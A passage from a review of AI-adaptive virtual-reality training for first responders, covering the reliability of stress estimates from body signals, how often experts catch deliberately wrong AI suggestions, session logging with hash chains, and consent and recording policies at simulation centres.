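A coloured circle under each trainee's virtual figure showed low, medium or high stress, based on a simple combination of heart rate and heart rate variability, not the random forest. All four trainers said they looked at it often and had a good overview throughout, though the trial did not test whether the colours were right. They also asked for future versions to let them add sounds and images during an exercise. The trial shows that trainers will consult a simple stress display while they work, but it does not show that they can judge a stream of AI proposals.

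The dashboard's designers also wanted it to persuade trainers to follow its recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with independent judgement. In *Persuasive XR Training*, Pretolesi and Zechner give the trainer the final say, but their interface is meant to persuade by presenting the system as an expert and showing evidence that a stressor worked in past sessions. That might make sense if the recommendations were known to be good. Pretolesi and colleagues became more cautious after trainers warned that persuasive reasons could mislead and many accepted a wrong suggestion in an experiment. They simplified the display and put warnings about confidence and data quality next to the accept button.

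### What later trials and systems added

*Human in the Loop for XR Training* (Pretolesi, Zechner and colleagues, 2023) describes its work on trainer control as a preliminary study. The project later ran six field trials in six countries, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. These led to practical advice, such as matching scenarios to trainees' experience and changing the context each time they repeat one. But no published trial has yet shown that the full process, from random forest to approved stressor, improves training.

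*When Seconds Count* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system that uses stress estimates to help trainees instead of challenging them. It places inexperienced doctors in a virtual-reality emergency in which a patient bleeds into the neck after thyroid surgery. The software changes the exercise without an instructor's approval. When it detects high stress, it can show a slow pulse of light to guide breathing, reduce background noise or have a virtual nurse offer encouragement. If the trainee hesitates too long, it replaces a short checklist with a detailed instruction and then an arrow pointing at the right object.

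In a trial with 26 participants, 9 of the 13 who received help finished within three minutes, compared with 2 of the 13 who did not. Body signals returned to baseline in about 5 seconds in the group that received help and 11 seconds in the other group. The difference in critical errors was not statistically significant.

These results support giving help but provide little evidence about whether the sensors triggered it at the right moment. All 13 people in the help group triggered it about 60 seconds into the exercise, when the patient suddenly deteriorated, as scheduled. A timer could have started the help at that point. A fairer test would compare help triggered by stress with the same help given at fixed times.

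The study also did not test whether trainees could manage later without the prompts. Senior doctors who advised on the design worried about this, and one compared the prompts to training wheels. An instructor can see when someone is relying on the prompts and turn them off, so supervision is still needed even if no one approves the prompts.

In *Wearable Biosignal and Pupillometry Analytics for Stress-Probe Evaluation*, Schneeberger, Pszeida and colleagues (2026) suggest that a future version of their software make actors more hostile only when a trainee is performing steadily and has a manageable level of stress. Their pilot in Vienna in December 2025 measured how 12 people reacted to hostile shouting at a simulated illegal checkpoint. The software did not yet adjust the scenario.

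In minute nine of the bus exercise, this rule would have blocked the proposal to make casualty 7 stop breathing. B's stress estimate was low, but B was standing still, which does not count as steady performance.

### How far to trust a stress estimate

Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, cite correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 between skin conductance and stress levels under standard protocols. But the sensor measures sweat-gland activity controlled by the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, so the signal does not show whether the trainee is frightened or enjoying the challenge.

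Published accuracy figures don't reliably predict how well a model will perform in a new training hall. Liu and Ning found that researchers concentrate on a few datasets, process the signals differently and sometimes let information from the test data leak into the model. In their own benchmark of five datasets, they trained models on all but one person and tested them on the person left out. Models using hand-designed features did better than deep-learning models that worked directly from the signal, which supports choosing something like a random forest. But the realism of the training data was a key factor in whether a model worked on a new dataset.

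Movement is the hardest problem in measuring first responders' stress. Zechner notes that most research on stress signals comes from laboratories where people hardly move, while physical training disturbs the sensors. Exercise also causes changes in the body that resemble stress. Someone doing chest compressions has a fast heartbeat and sweaty skin even if she is calm.

Combining signals helps less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues' software reports stress when at least two of three measures indicate it: heart rate, heart-rate variability and skin conductance. Suppose each gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least two would be wrong together with probability

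3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8% of the time. But physical effort can affect all three at once, so their errors are not independent and the true rate could be much higher. Their participants were seated, with the sensors on the hand they used less, which avoided most of this problem. Paramedics kneeling beside casualties cannot avoid it.

The baseline can cause errors in the opposite direction. The same software measures a resting baseline for one minute and treats a heart rate more than 30% above it as a sign of stress. If a trainee's true resting rate is 70 beats per minute, the threshold is 91. If she is nervous during the baseline and her heart rate is 90, the threshold becomes 117. If her heart rate later reaches 110, she would appear by this measure to be coping, and a system that adds stressors could make things worse. An anxious trainee is therefore more likely to get extra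 pressure, which is what the MED1stMR users feared.

Whoever approves a system that relies on a threshold should check how the code defines it. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that heart-rate variability falls by about 35% under acute stress, but describe their threshold as "less than 35% of the baseline value". For a baseline of 60 milliseconds, a 35% fall gives 39 milliseconds, while 35% of the baseline is 21. The second rule would miss many people whom the first would flag.

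Five-second windows add more uncertainty. At 60 beats per minute, a window contains about five heartbeats, too few for a stable measure of heart rate variability. A single skin response takes one to three seconds to rise and another two to ten to fall halfway back, so it can easily run past the end of the window. Schneeberger and colleagues advise caution with very short windows. Their pilot also lost a lot of data, leaving valid eye tracking for only five of the twelve participants.

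Trainers in the MED1stMR trial sometimes could not tell whether a trainee was struggling with the medical task or with the headset, and a stress estimate cannot distinguish between the two. The trainers asked for more practice before the session, which would help.

A stress estimate is good enough to prompt an instructor to check on a trainee, but not to justify adding a stressor by itself. Schneeberger and colleagues want displays to emphasise "episodes, not diagnoses". A display would flag a moment when stress, attention and performance are inconsistent, and leave the interpretation to the instructor.

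### Who is responsible for the event

Argasiński objects that stress-triggered events obscure who decided on them, a problem that better sensors would not solve. The airport design includes a proposed system that compares heart and skin signals with the trainee's baseline, calculates an engagement score and makes new events available when the score falls. Everyone can see who made the decision when an instructor sends in a grieving relative, but if a falling score triggers the same event, it may look like a consequence of the trainee's own lack of engagement, which hides the people who chose the score, the threshold and the relative.

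An automatic trigger also strengthens the earlier objection to using distressed people as difficulty settings. When a falling score brings in a grieving relative, the relative's suffering becomes, in Argasiński's words, an "actuator in a control loop", something the software switches on to bring the score back up. A casualty's sudden death can teach trainees to reassess patients, but that purpose is lost if the software triggers the death only to raise a score.

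Instructors also use suffering to make exercises harder, and did so long before AI. Having a person trigger a crude event does not make it respectful. But an instructor can explain afterwards why the relative appeared at that moment, and the trainee can disagree. When the trigger is automatic, someone must be ready to answer for the rule behind it. An accept button restores a visible decision-maker only if the instructor had time to think and could have refused.

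Measurement may also influence which events designers develop. Of the 40 pressure events in the airport documents, the team developed 20 in more detail because it expected them to produce easily observed reactions. Most of these 20 involve people who scream, plead, criticise or threaten, and only two, a storm and fog, are environmental. The team left engine noise, a fuel leak and a wrong briefing less developed. These events would also test a rescuer's judgement, without using anyone's grief, so they are good candidates for automatic adaptation.

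Besides the limits, pauses, overrides and records mentioned earlier, Argasiński proposes getting consent for adaptive sensing, letting trainees see what the system inferred about them, checking whether it makes more errors for some groups, setting rules for stopping, and providing support after the session. Argasiński tested none of these safeguards, but most need few resources and are worth adopting without waiting for a trial.

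### When to stop

These studies don't establish a stress score at which an exercise must end. The decision to end it should depend on what people say and do, and a low stress score should never override a trainee's request to stop.

Distress can be silent. Young doctors who helped Zhang and colleagues design their system described freezing in emergencies, even though they knew what to do. If a trainee stops acting, the instructor can pause new events and speak to her by name, outside the scenario. If she answers clearly and wants to continue, the exercise can resume with less pressure. If she does not answer, seems unable to think or remains very upset, the exercise should stop for her, and someone should stay with her.

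Nausea, dizziness or disorientation is a reason to take off the headset at once. Lowering the difficulty will not help, because the display may be causing the problem. Nausea can also make people sweat, so the software may classify sickness as stress and offer breathing exercises to someone who needs to sit down.

Physical danger requires an immediate stop for everyone it could affect. In MED1stMR, up to four trainees wearing headsets move around a ten-by-ten-metre area that also contains manikins. A possible collision, a real injury, chest pain or a building alarm should end the exercise. The stop call should be a phrase that no actor will say in character, since "help" and "stop" are normal lines at a staged accident.

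The stop control must work even if the AI has crashed, and it should let headset wearers see the real room. If the exercise resumes, AI adaptation should stay off until the instructor turns it back on. The sensors will probably need a new baseline, because a trainee who has just been frightened may take a while to calm down.

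## How often experts catch the AI's mistakes

An accept button protects trainees only if the instructor rejects the AI's bad suggestions. To test whether experienced trainers do this, Pretolesi and colleagues showed 17 of them a deliberately wrong suggestion, and eight rejected it.

### The misleading-suggestion experiment

The trainers taught medical first responders in Belgium, Spain and Greece and had 15 years of training experience on average. They watched recorded exercises on a desktop computer, next to an interface that showed the AI's estimate of the trainee's arousal and a reason for each suggestion. One recording showed a trainee in a neutral state and another showed a trainee under stress. Each recording came with two suggestions to raise the pressure, such as by adding a siren or an aggressive dog.

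Both suggestions were appropriate for the neutral recording. The second was wrong for the stressful one, because the trainee was already under stress and the AI had estimated that they were not. A trainer who believed the recording over the estimate should have rejected the suggestion, but nine of the 17 did not. Pretolesi and colleagues had expected trust to fall after the misleading suggestion, but ratings of trust and transparency stayed high overall, although the trainers who rejected it tended to report lower trust.

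With only 17 people, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 72%. Using recordings could also have raised or lowered the rate. The trainers didn't have to run an exercise at the same time, so they had more attention to spare than they would in a training hall. But they couldn't walk over to the trainee, and no real person would suffer if they got it wrong.

The 2026 paper also describes its design in two different ways. The methods section describes the two recordings above, with one wrong suggestion. The results section describes a two-by-two design, in which the researchers varied the trainee's stress and the accuracy of the body signals separately. That would give four combinations, two with misleading signals, which would make it less clear what "8 of 17" counts.

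Two missing comparisons matter more. The paper does not report how often trainers rejected the appropriate suggestions, so a trainer who dislikes aggressive dogs would count as having caught the error. Also, no group of trainers judged the same recordings without AI, and some of the nine might have added the stressor even without it.

In a trial with lung pathologists reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologists' diagnoses matched the wrong answer in 93 of them. Counting all 93 as errors caused by the AI would overstate its influence, because in 81 of them the diagnosis made without AI was also wrong. Only 12 went from right to wrong. But at most 39 of the 120 can have been right without AI, so the pathologists lost at least 31% (12 of 39) of the correct answers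 they would otherwise have given in these readings.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has better-controlled experiments, though they concern diagnosis and treatment, not the supervision of trainees.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other group's had errors planted in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

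In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 American clinicians treat cases of acute respiratory failure, three without AI and then six with AI scores for the likely causes. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had 20 radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with the experts or was far off.

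| Study | Participants | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | 44 AI-trained physicians | Error-free advice | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 125 clinicians who saw every AI score | No AI | 62% | 50% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 early-stage residents | Correct advice | 77.3% | 45.3% |
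| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 advanced residents | Correct advice | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the groups. In the trial in Pakistan, half the cases in the misled group came with sound advice, so the loss on the other half was probably larger than the average. Early-stage residents' performance fell most when the AI rated a malignant case as low risk, with the share who chose the right management dropping from 92% to 48%.

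Experience usually helps, but how much varies widely. Advanced residents' performance barely changed, although there were only ten of them. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In an older mammography experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong AI suggestions reduced correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

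The first-responder trainers were experienced too. Experience may help mainly people who can do the AI's task themselves to catch its mistakes. An advanced resident can estimate cancer risk from a report, but a veteran paramedic instructor has no practice at estimating arousal from skin conductance.

People are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the ratings reflected whether the AI had changed students' minds, regardless of whether the change was good.

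### When doctors did catch the errors

The best catch rate comes from a study that resembled a training session. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulation suite with a manikin, a chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure before seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe.

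Doctors were then asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. An instructor makes a similar decision about whether to stop a stressor. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92%. Senior doctors did not do significantly better than juniors, who asked for help far more often.

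Several conditions made the task easier than approving a stressor. The doctors were under no time pressure, had one patient at a time and had already committed to a dose. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, which gave them a reason to be careful.

### Why sign-off fails

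Evidence that time pressure makes experts miss the AI's mistakes is mixed. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case on average and still followed bad advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology study in which AI advice reinforced mistakes pathologists had already made, and time pressure weakened that effect. Perhaps hurried people sometimes ignore the advice altogether. In a live exercise, though, ten seconds may be too short for the instructor to look at the trainee properly, leaving only the screen to rely on.

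The reason shown on the screen can make this worse. "Stress is below the 70% threshold" may accurately describe what the software calculated even if the sensor has slipped. It explains the proposal but gives the instructor no way to check it. Pretolesi and colleagues write of the "persuasive pull of tidy rationales", and the lead author admits being persuaded by plausible rationales while testing the interfaces.

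A third problem is that mistakes are harder to catch when they are rare, and in most experiments they are common. The AI in those experiments was wrong in a third to a half of the cases, compared with 2.3% of readings in the lung pathology trial. An instructor who has approved forty sensible proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be sensible too, so experts may well catch a smaller share of mistakes in real use than in the experiments.

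Unfamiliar errors are also easy to miss. Stuart, Aul and colleagues found in *The Effect of Virtual Humans Making Verbal Communication Mistakes on Learners' Perspectives* (2022) that nursing students struggled to notice when a virtual nurse named the wrong leg, a mistake that rarely happens in hospitals. The researchers knew of the problem from an earlier simulation, in which a virtual character had named the wrong leg by accident. The developers didn't notice until later, and 98.55% of students missed the mistake even though they could see the injury.

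Spoken mistakes may be harder to catch than written ones. Stuart and colleagues cite a study in which 13% of students noticed a dosage error spoken by a virtual character, and two others in which roughly 44% and 60% noticed one on paper. The studies differed in other ways, but the gap is a good reason for anyone approving an AI-played caller to read transcripts as well as listen.

The last problem is that the instructor may have no view of her own. In the bus exercise, she had been watching C when the proposal about B arrived. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, automation bias increases as an output becomes harder to verify. A stress estimate is very hard to verify because nobody in the room can see a trainee's skin conductance. But a chance to look is not enough by itself, since most of the 17 trainers went along with the estimate even with the recording in front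 of them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

If instructors had to judge the trainee first, they would at least notice when the AI disagreed with them. Festor and colleagues' result fits this idea. In some cases the nurse afterwards made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctors' minds, and the doctors changed the dose only 5% of the time. But the study had no group that saw the AI's dose first, so it cannot show that deciding first made the difference.

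*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested workflows in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both workflows did better than conventional resources, but people working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. This supports consulting AI at either point, but does not show which order catches more bad advice.

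Deciding first also has drawbacks. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped little once doctors had formed a hypothesis. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Losing safe recommendations might be serious in intensive care, but it is usually worth accepting in training, because a trainee who misses one siren loses very little.

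A dashboard could require the trainer to tap "coping", "struggling" or "haven't looked" before it shows the estimate. Tapping "haven't looked" would cancel any proposal to add pressure. Nobody has tested this on trainers, but it would take about a second and would have stopped the proposal about B.

### Showing uncertainty

The strongest direct test of a remedy also comes from Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians with AI training diagnose six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three cases. One randomly assigned group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

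The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a score of ChatGPT's own confidence. A stress model's own confidence score may give less protection, because it can be high even when a loose sensor has made the result wrong. An independent check on the signal, such as whether the sensor still touches the skin, would be a better equivalent of the traffic light.

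Showing people more of how a system works does not necessarily make them trust it more. In another experiment by Pretolesi and colleagues, 36 people each used one of four displays to work with a partly autonomous search-and-rescue robot. The robot presented options and its uncertainty, and the person made the decision. The flat two-dimensional display scored higher for explainability than immersive virtual reality, but trust and transparency did not differ significantly between displays.

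However, participants who gave higher transparency ratings tended to report lower trust. The statistical model, which also included ill effects such as motion sickness, explained only about 12% of the variation in trust. Pretolesi and colleagues suggest that too much exposure to a system's inner workings can make it seem less reliable. It is just as possible that participants who understood the robot better noticed how unsure it was. The ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they don't show who made better decisions.

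Lower trust doesn't always mean that people catch more mistakes. It was associated with correct rejection among the 17 trainers, but Stuart and colleagues found that students who initially considered the virtual nurse less trustworthy were more likely to miss her dangerous mistakes. A vendor's survey reporting high trust among instructors is therefore weak evidence of safety, and counting the wrong proposals they reject is much more informative.

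### Explanations

Explanations can raise overall accuracy without making people better at rejecting errors. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, compared with 63% to 80% for those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses.

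Step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably help radiologists reject wrong advice compared with a diagnosis given with little or no explanation, which they followed 25% to 31% of the time when it was wrong. It looks effective only beside the list, which made radiologists worse at rejecting wrong advice, perhaps because five named options seemed to cover every possibility. GPT-4 itself was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

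Other studies suggest that people don't use explanations to look for errors. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but paid no extra attention to their explanations. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a triage exercise with 263 people without medical training, in which explanations affected trust most when the participant already agreed with the AI. In an earlier trial by Jabbour's group, described in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice.

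The most useful explanation for a stressor would probably be one the instructor can check by looking up at the exercise, such as "B has not touched casualty 7 for 40 seconds" rather than "low arousal".

### A second reviewer

Suppose two trainers each miss wrong proposals at the experiment's rate of 9 in 17. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same wrong proposal with probability (9/17)² = 0.28, so together they would catch 72%, compared with 47% for one trainer alone. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both trainers read the same tidy reason for the proposal. If they always made the same mistakes, the pair would still catch only 47%.

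The second person should therefore start from different information. A colleague beside the trainee who reports what she sees before hearing the proposal is a better check than another person who only approves it. In the intensive-care study, asking for a senior opinion accounted for the rise from 83% to 92%, but Festor and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the senior doctor would reject the unsafe dose.

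AI can also get in the way of colleagues checking each other. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (2026), Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi gave four of eight student teams access to ChatGPT during trauma simulations. Those teams made no more accurate decisions than the others and discussed the cases less actively. With only eight teams, the difference in teamwork scores could be due to chance.

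### Fewer approvals

No trial in this group varied how many proposals a person had to approve, so the case for fewer approvals rests mostly on arithmetic. If an AI makes 40 proposals and one is wrong, the instructor has to review all 40 to find it. If 30 that seem harmless are applied automatically, she has only ten to review and more time for each, but this helps only if the wrong proposal is among those ten.

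The closest evidence concerns software that withholds doubtful advice. In the second half of their experiment, Jabbour and colleagues replaced the AI's wrong scores with a message telling 134 clinicians that the model deferred to them. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong scores and 62% without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level, but clinicians missed 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, up from 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing score to mean that nothing was wrong.

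Even this partial recovery relied on unusually good filtering, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, and real software wouldn't have them. Clinicians who had used such tools before coped better with the missing scores, but they were also more likely to be older and to be physicians.

An instructor could make the same mistake about a blank stress display, easily taking "no estimate" to mean "no problem". The screen should therefore display a message that the sensor has lost contact and that she should look at B.

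### Weak safeguard or weak design

These results support two different conclusions about human approval.

The pessimistic interpretation is that human approval is a weak safeguard, however carefully it is designed. Doctors with AI training followed bad advice that they were free to ignore. The remedies recovered only part of the loss. The traffic light gained 7.6 points, while planted errors had led to a loss of 14 points, after statistical adjustment, in the earlier trial in Pakistan. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians. Errors in real use will also be rarer and often subtler than the planted ones.

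The more hopeful conclusion is that researchers have mostly tested poorly designed approval procedures. The 17 trainers saw the AI's estimate, reason and suggestion without first having to record their own view of the trainee. Intensive-care doctors who committed to a view beforehand stopped most unsafe doses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* also reports encouraging results, as cardiologists usually spotted the model's invented findings and made fewer errors overall when using it.

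The hopeful view is more convincing for work done before and after a session, when a reviewer has time to reach her own judgement first. During a live exercise few instructors have that time, so the pessimistic view is the safer basis for planning. Nobody has yet run a fair test, which would show trainers the same wrong stressors on two dashboards, one of which prompts them for their judgement first.

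For now, whoever sets the safety limits should make them tight enough to keep the exercise safe even if the instructor taps "accept" every time, because about half the trainers in the experiment did so when they shouldn't have.

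## What to record so that a session can be reconstructed

When an instructor accepts a wrong suggestion, someone must be able to find the mistake afterwards. A video of the room shows what the trainee did, but not what the AI proposed, which data it used or how long the instructor took to decide. Argasiński asks whether everyone can reconstruct an event, including who or what triggered it and which responses the design allowed.

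### From questions to log fields

| Question after the session | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Why did this event happen? | The suggestion, the reason on the screen and the result of the safety-limits check |
| Who or what started it? | Trigger authority: the scenario's opening, elapsed time, a trainee's action, the instructor or a stress estimate |
| What data did the AI use? | Model, prompt and limits versions; inputs and their quality; confidence |
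| What did the instructor decide, and how fast? | Time shown, time answered, decision and reason |
| What changed in the exercise? | The command, the confirmed effect and any later override |
| What could the trainee do? | The responses available at that moment |

When an AI proposes an event and an instructor accepts it, the log should list both under trigger authority, so that it shows who proposed the event and who approved it. The log should also include proposals that the instructor rejected or let expire, because otherwise nobody can count how many bad ones the instructor caught.

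Centres can easily forget to record version numbers. Without them, nobody can tell whether the model that made an odd proposal was the one the centre had approved. For an AI-played patient, the log also needs the prompt, any material the software retrieved and the patient's exact words, since the same prompt may produce a different reply next time.

The instructor's reason is the hardest field to fill. In their experiment on misleading suggestions, Pretolesi and colleagues logged each decision, the response time and a written reason, but still concluded that "logging captured what happened more readily than why". An instructor running a live exercise has no time to type, but she could tap one of a few preset reasons and explain further straight after the session, in an entry marked as late.

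### Minute nine, reconstructed

Suppose the instructor in the bus exercise accepts the proposal to make casualty 7 stop breathing. The AI's report later lists trainee B's time to open the casualty's airway as 44 seconds, against a target of 30. B objects that the casualty was still breathing for part of that time.

The header of this invented log lists version 3.2 of the scenario, version 1.8 of the stress model, version 4 of the explanation prompt and version 5 of the safety limits. All times are in minutes and seconds from the start.

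| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 08:20 | Manikin 7 | B finishes the first check |
| 08:48 | B's skin sensor | Contact lost |
| 09:02 | Stress model | Estimate 31%, confidence high. Heart signal valid; skin signal repeated from 08:48 |
| 09:04 | Recommender | Proposes that casualty 7 stop breathing. Reason shown: "B's stress is below 70%." Limits check passed |
| 09:07 | Instructor's tablet | Accepted. Reason blank |
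| 09:07 | Exercise software | Command sent. Trigger authority: stress estimate, approved by instructor |
| 09:26 | Manikin 7 | Breathing stops. B can open the airway, change the triage card or call for help |
| 09:51 | Manikin 7 | Airway opened |
| 10:05 | Instructor's tablet | Override: no more stressors for B. Reason: "B was frozen" |

B is right. The report's timing started when the instructor tapped "accept", but the manikin didn't stop breathing until 19 seconds later. B opened the airway 25 seconds after that, within the target. A log that recorded only the command would have supported the wrong score.

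The proposal should not have reached the tablet. The safety limits ruled out stress-based proposals when sensor data were missing or poor, and B's skin sensor had lost contact 16 seconds earlier. The software had repeated the last reading, so the limits check received a number and let the proposal through. The centre therefore needs to get the software fixed as well as talk to the instructor.

She accepted within three seconds. The room camera's clock was four seconds fast throughout, so when the footage shows her turning towards B at 09:10, the time was 09:06, and she had about a second to look before she tapped. The log can't show what she thought in that second. Her note at 10:05 doesn't settle it either, because by then she had seen how B reacted.

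### Clocks and missing data

All devices should take the time from the same source so that their records line up. The operator can also clap at the start and end, where the cameras and microphones will pick it up, to reveal any remaining difference. If the camera had started on time and drifted steadily to four seconds fast over the twenty minutes, it would have been about 1.8 seconds fast at minute nine. The instructor would then have turned at about 09:08, a second *after* approving the event.

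*Mixed Reality-Supported Training of First Responder Skills in International Crisis Situations* (Aumayr, Peer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends headset logs, eye-tracking data and selected heart signals to a central store and matches them with markers in the scenario. The system also logs calibration, tracking problems and technical interruptions. Other centres should log these too, because a trainee who stops moving may be looking at a frozen image.

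Equipment that works in a demonstration may still leave large gaps in recordings of ordinary classes. *Lessons Learnt from a Multimodal Learning Analytics Deployment In-the-wild* (2023) reports on two years of nursing simulations with microphones, position sensors and wristbands. In the first year, microphones costing about $17 each recorded every team member in only 23 of 57 sessions. The researchers replaced them with models costing about $300. The vendor's software prevented live synchronisation of the wristbands, which measured heart activity and skin conductance. A university computer restarted for an update while collecting data.

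People may not notice missing data. One teacher was puzzled by a chart until a student pointed out that it covered only three members of the team. Others admitted trying to explain patterns that made no sense to them. Jin, Echeverria and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 nursing students about similar charts for *FATE in MMLA*. One chart left out a nurse. On another, a student who had been talking to a patient's relative appeared to be doing nothing, because the system had no data on the relative. A log should therefore mark each missing signal as "no data", and the report should repeat that label beside any affected score.

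### Protection against editing, and replay

Pretolesi and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes. One common method is a hash chain. A mathematical function H turns each entry into a short code, or hash, that also depends on the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ joins the two. If someone later changes the blank reason at 09:07 to "B looked calm", that entry's hash and every hash after it will no longer match.

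Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the centre should send the final hash to an outside party, such as the examinations office, as soon as the session ends. The chain can then show that nobody has changed those entries since, but not that they were true in the first place. Staff can correct mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the old one.

A replay should use the stored events and words instead of running the model again, because a second run may turn out differently. Rerunning the software is useful for checking whether a corrected version would block the proposal. Reviewers should first see only what the instructor could see at the time. The lost sensor contact is obvious in the log, but if her tablet didn't show it, she can't be blamed for missing it.

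### Logs for learning and logs for accountability

A log made for learning can be short and selective. Aumayr and colleagues use body signals to find moments worth replaying, such as a missed cue or a delayed response. Once B has discussed such a moment, the centre may have no reason to keep the record of it.

A log made for accountability has to include every proposal, even the uneventful ones, with the name of whoever approved each and the versions in use. Most of this information concerns the software and the instructor, so keeping it conflicts less with protecting trainees. After a practice session, the centre could keep the decision log, with a code in place of B's name, and delete the video and most of the heart data. It might keep 30 seconds of sensor data on either side of each proposal until staff have reviewed the session. If the hash chain contains the video's hash rather than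 the video itself, staff can still verify the rest of the log after deleting the video.

In an exam, the centre needs the recording of the trainee as well. MSU Texas' *Confidentiality Policy* tells instructors to make the purpose of each session clear, and that purpose shouldn't change afterwards. A student interviewed by Jin and colleagues worried about recordings being used to judge people who "didn't know they would be judged".

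### Consent and refusal

A signed consent form is weak evidence that trainees know what a centre records. Jin and colleagues interviewed 14 students, and only five had read the whole consent statement, which was just over two pages long. In *Lessons Learnt from a Multimodal Learning Analytics Deployment In-the-wild*, all 20 students interviewed remembered the wristband, microphone and position sensor, but only two mentioned the video. The teachers found that a talk of one or two minutes, with time for questions, worked better than an online form and a video sent in advance.

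Consent also has to be voluntary. A nursing student quoted in *Debriefing Model for Psychological Safety in Nursing Simulations* said of being recorded, "I would like to refuse, but I have to agree". What happens to trainees who refuse varies widely:

- George Washington University's *GW SON SAIL Center AV Recording Policy* excludes them from the simulation.
- University of Tennessee's *Sim Media Capture* (2019) lets the lead instructor either excuse the trainee or stop recording where that trainee is involved.
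- California Health Sciences University's *Simulation Video Recording Policy 2023* (2023) lets students decline even in high-stakes tests. If staff record them anyway, they can sit with staff to make sure the files are deleted.

The California rule gives trainees the most freedom, but a student who declines and then fails has no recording to support an appeal. A centre should explain this before the exam and offer a second examiner who takes written notes.

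Refusals also affect other trainees' records. In the nursing project, 57% of enrolled students consented in the first year and 39% in the second, so some team charts were incomplete. One student said the data couldn't show how well she communicated, because she had mostly talked to a colleague whose data were missing.

Trainees need to be able to consent separately to the recording of body signals and to the reuse of their data by developers. Tennessee's form, which participants sign once, covers video, audio and photographs for education, quality improvement and marketing. A trainee who agrees to be filmed for debriefing has not obviously agreed to give a vendor her heart data. *Demonstrating Tactical Combat Casualty Care in Simulated Environments*, a protocol for a US military study, describes a more careful approach to training algorithms on simulation recordings. The researchers tell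 participants explicitly that the data include the simulated patients' faces and body signals, check the recordings within a week, and delete any segments showing people who did not consent.

### Retention, access and discipline

ASTEC's *Video Recording and Photography Policy*, from the University of Arizona's simulation centre, lets instructors watch live without recording, record for the debriefing and have the file deleted straight afterwards, or request a copy in advance and tell trainees why they are keeping it. The policy suits practice sessions well because instructors must justify keeping a recording.

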